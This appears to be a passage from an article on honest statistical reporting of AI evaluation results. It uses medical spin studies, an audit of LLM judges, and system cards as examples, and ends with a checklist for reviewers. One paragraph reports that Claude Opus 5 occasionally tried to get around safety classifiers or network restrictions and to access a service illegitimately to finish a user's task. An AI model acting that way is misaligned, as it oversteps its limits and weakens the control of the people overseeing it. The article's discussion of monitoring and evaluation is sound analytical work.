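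Spin appeared in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58.3%), the main-text conclusions of 36 reports (50.0%) and the titles of 13 (18.0%). The conclusions of 17 abstracts (23.6%) discussed only how effective the treatment was.

Two later reviews of narrower fields found similar or higher rates of spin. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found it in the abstract's conclusions in 44 of 78 acupuncture trials (56.4%), and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it somewhere in the abstract in 40 of 51 dental trials (78.4%).

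Such wording influences experienced readers. Boutron's team later gave 300 clinicians an abstract from a cancer trial with a non-significant main outcome, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The clinicians included trial investigators and people who had written trial reports. The half who received a version rewritten to contain spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other half did.

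These figures are for medicine, and the rates may be higher or lower in AI evaluations. But a split result makes the same habits tempting, because part of it is always favourable.

Some writers open with whichever half of the result looks better. In the dental trials, 10 of the 51 abstracts emphasised a single significant outcome or time point and passed over the main outcomes that were not significant. Here, that would mean leading with the 8-point fall on test-like prompts. A critic of the update could mislead readers just as easily by leading with the 9 prompts on which only the new version was flagged.

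Another mistake is to describe a result that missed significance as "trending towards" an improvement, which suggests that more data would make it significant. Suppose a comparison gives p = 0.08 and the evaluator doubles the number of prompts. If the versions don't differ, the combined result has only about a 15% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in the same direction. Kaplan's borderline result on accepting being stopped or modified mostly disappeared on new questions. It is better to report the interval without mentioning a trend.

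Evaluators may also leave out the measures that did not change. A team that tests 20 behaviours and reports only the two that changed may have said nothing false, but readers can't take the other 18 tests into account. A table of all 20 results in an appendix solves the problem and takes almost no work.

The most serious mistake for a safety team is to call an inconclusive result safe. In six of the 78 acupuncture trials, researchers claimed that treatments were equivalent or comparably effective because the difference was not significant. In the deception test, the equivalence bound is 2.6 points, or nearly two thirds of the old version's flag rate. "No evidence of increased deception" is true, but many readers will take it as evidence that deception did not increase.

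Fixing the analysis in advance makes some of this harder but doesn't guarantee honest wording. Spin appeared in 27 of the 52 registered acupuncture trials (51.9%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones (65.4%). The interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +36 points, so the evidence that registration reduces spin is inconclusive.

### A two-part hypothesis that half held

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, is a good example of how to report a split result. The study fixed its hypotheses before collecting data. One of them, "silent drift", predicted that a new version of a judge would grade more harshly or leniently but agree with human graders as well as before. This could happen if, for example, the new version took the same number of points off every essay. People who monitor only agreement would miss the change.

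Both parts had to hold for the hypothesis to succeed. For the second part, the 90% interval for the change in agreement had to lie within ±0.02. The table gives the results for five updates, where a positive shift means the judge became more lenient.

| Update | Shift in score (out of 1,000) | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
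| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in score were significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of the updates met the requirement for agreement. The study's abstract and summary of outcomes both report the hypothesis as refuted, and the summary states separately that the part about harshness held in all five cases. The study could easily have led with the five significant shifts and described them as confirmation that judges drift.

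"Refuted" is slightly too strong for the Opus and Llama updates. Agreement clearly changed for both Sonnet updates and the Nova update, because their intervals lie entirely outside ±0.02. It probably changed for Opus too, but perhaps by less than that margin, and the result for Llama is undetermined. Silent drift therefore remains possible for Opus and Llama, as readers can see from the published intervals.

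The audit also discloses a result that went the other way. Its planned comparison suggested that judges show a stronger halo effect than trained humans, but the result cleared the required margin by only 0.016, and the judges and humans had scored different kinds of essay. A later check on the same essays and traits reversed the direction, and no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human raters. The audit labels this check exploratory, leaves the question open, and notes that the check might never have been run if the planned comparison had failed.

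An appendix lists every departure from the plan that affected a result. But outsiders have to trust that the plan came first, because the author controls the system that holds the original record, and the public copy went online after the data were collected.

### Two system cards

A *system card* is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares two models on a behaviour far rarer than deception in the invented test. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. According to the card's summary, such attempts occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate it calls "comparable" to that of Mythos 5, an earlier model.

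That sentence names the behaviour, gives an upper limit on its rate and says what the percentage is a share of. The summary adds that the attempts were meant to complete the user's task, not to pursue any independent goal, which readers couldn't learn from a rate.

The number of cases determines whether "comparable" is justified, but the sentence doesn't give it. If monitoring had caught 10 cases from each model in equal numbers of completions, the true rate for Opus 5 could be between about 0.4 and 2.4 times that of Mythos 5. With 100 cases each, the range would be about 0.8 to 1.3. Knowing that both rates are below 0.01% doesn't show that they are comparable, because one could be 0.009% and the other 0.001%.

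Some items on the list don't apply to monitoring of real use. The two models received different requests, so there are no paired differences, cell counts or correlation. The report has to show that the models did similar work, since a model that spends more time on long tasks with internet access has more chances to run into a network restriction. The monitor replaces the judge, and its sensitivity matters more than usual. If Opus 5's attempts were harder to spot, the two models could have equal rates of caught attempts even though Opus 5 made more attempts.

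A stronger sentence would give the number of cases and completions for each model, the ratio of the rates with its interval, and the monitor's estimated miss rate. A reviewer should look for these figures in the body of the card before relying on the word "comparable".

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims more broadly that the new model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. "Significantly" could mean that the difference passed a statistical test or just that it was large, and a report should make clear which is meant. The overview also claims a Pareto improvement, meaning an improvement in one respect without a loss in another, in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. Supporting this claim requires showing that neither measure got noticeably worse, so each needs a non-inferiority margin.

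The test requests came from real use and from people trying to provoke unsafe replies. If OpenAI chose any of them because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on them, regression to the mean would bias the comparison towards the new model. A report should therefore explain how the developer selected the requests.

Other reports could copy the full system card's dated list of corrections. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also updated some alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with an older model now needs to check that both scores come from the same version of the test.

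### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should be able to answer these questions from the report alone. If an answer is missing, the reviewer should ask for it before accepting the conclusion.

1. Do the four counts add up to the number of prompts, and do they reproduce both rates and the difference?
2. Is the interval about as wide as the counts imply? With independent prompts and one reply per version, it should extend about 1.96 × √(churn/n) on each side, or 1.9 points in the deception test. A much narrower interval suggests that someone counted paraphrases or repeated replies as separate prompts.
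3. Would the conclusion survive if one or two discordant examples had gone the other way?
4. How does the churn compare with the churn between two runs of the old version under the same settings?
5. If the report claims that nothing changed, what margin did the evaluator set beforehand, and does the 90% interval lie inside it?
6. Did the same version of the judge score both sets of replies, and what was its false positive rate on each?
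7. How many behaviours and prompt properties did the evaluator examine, including those that showed nothing?
8. Which result did the evaluator plan to treat as the main one, and does the summary open with it?
9. Does the headline describe flags on these prompts, deception on prompts of this kind, or deception in ordinary use, and did the test measure that?
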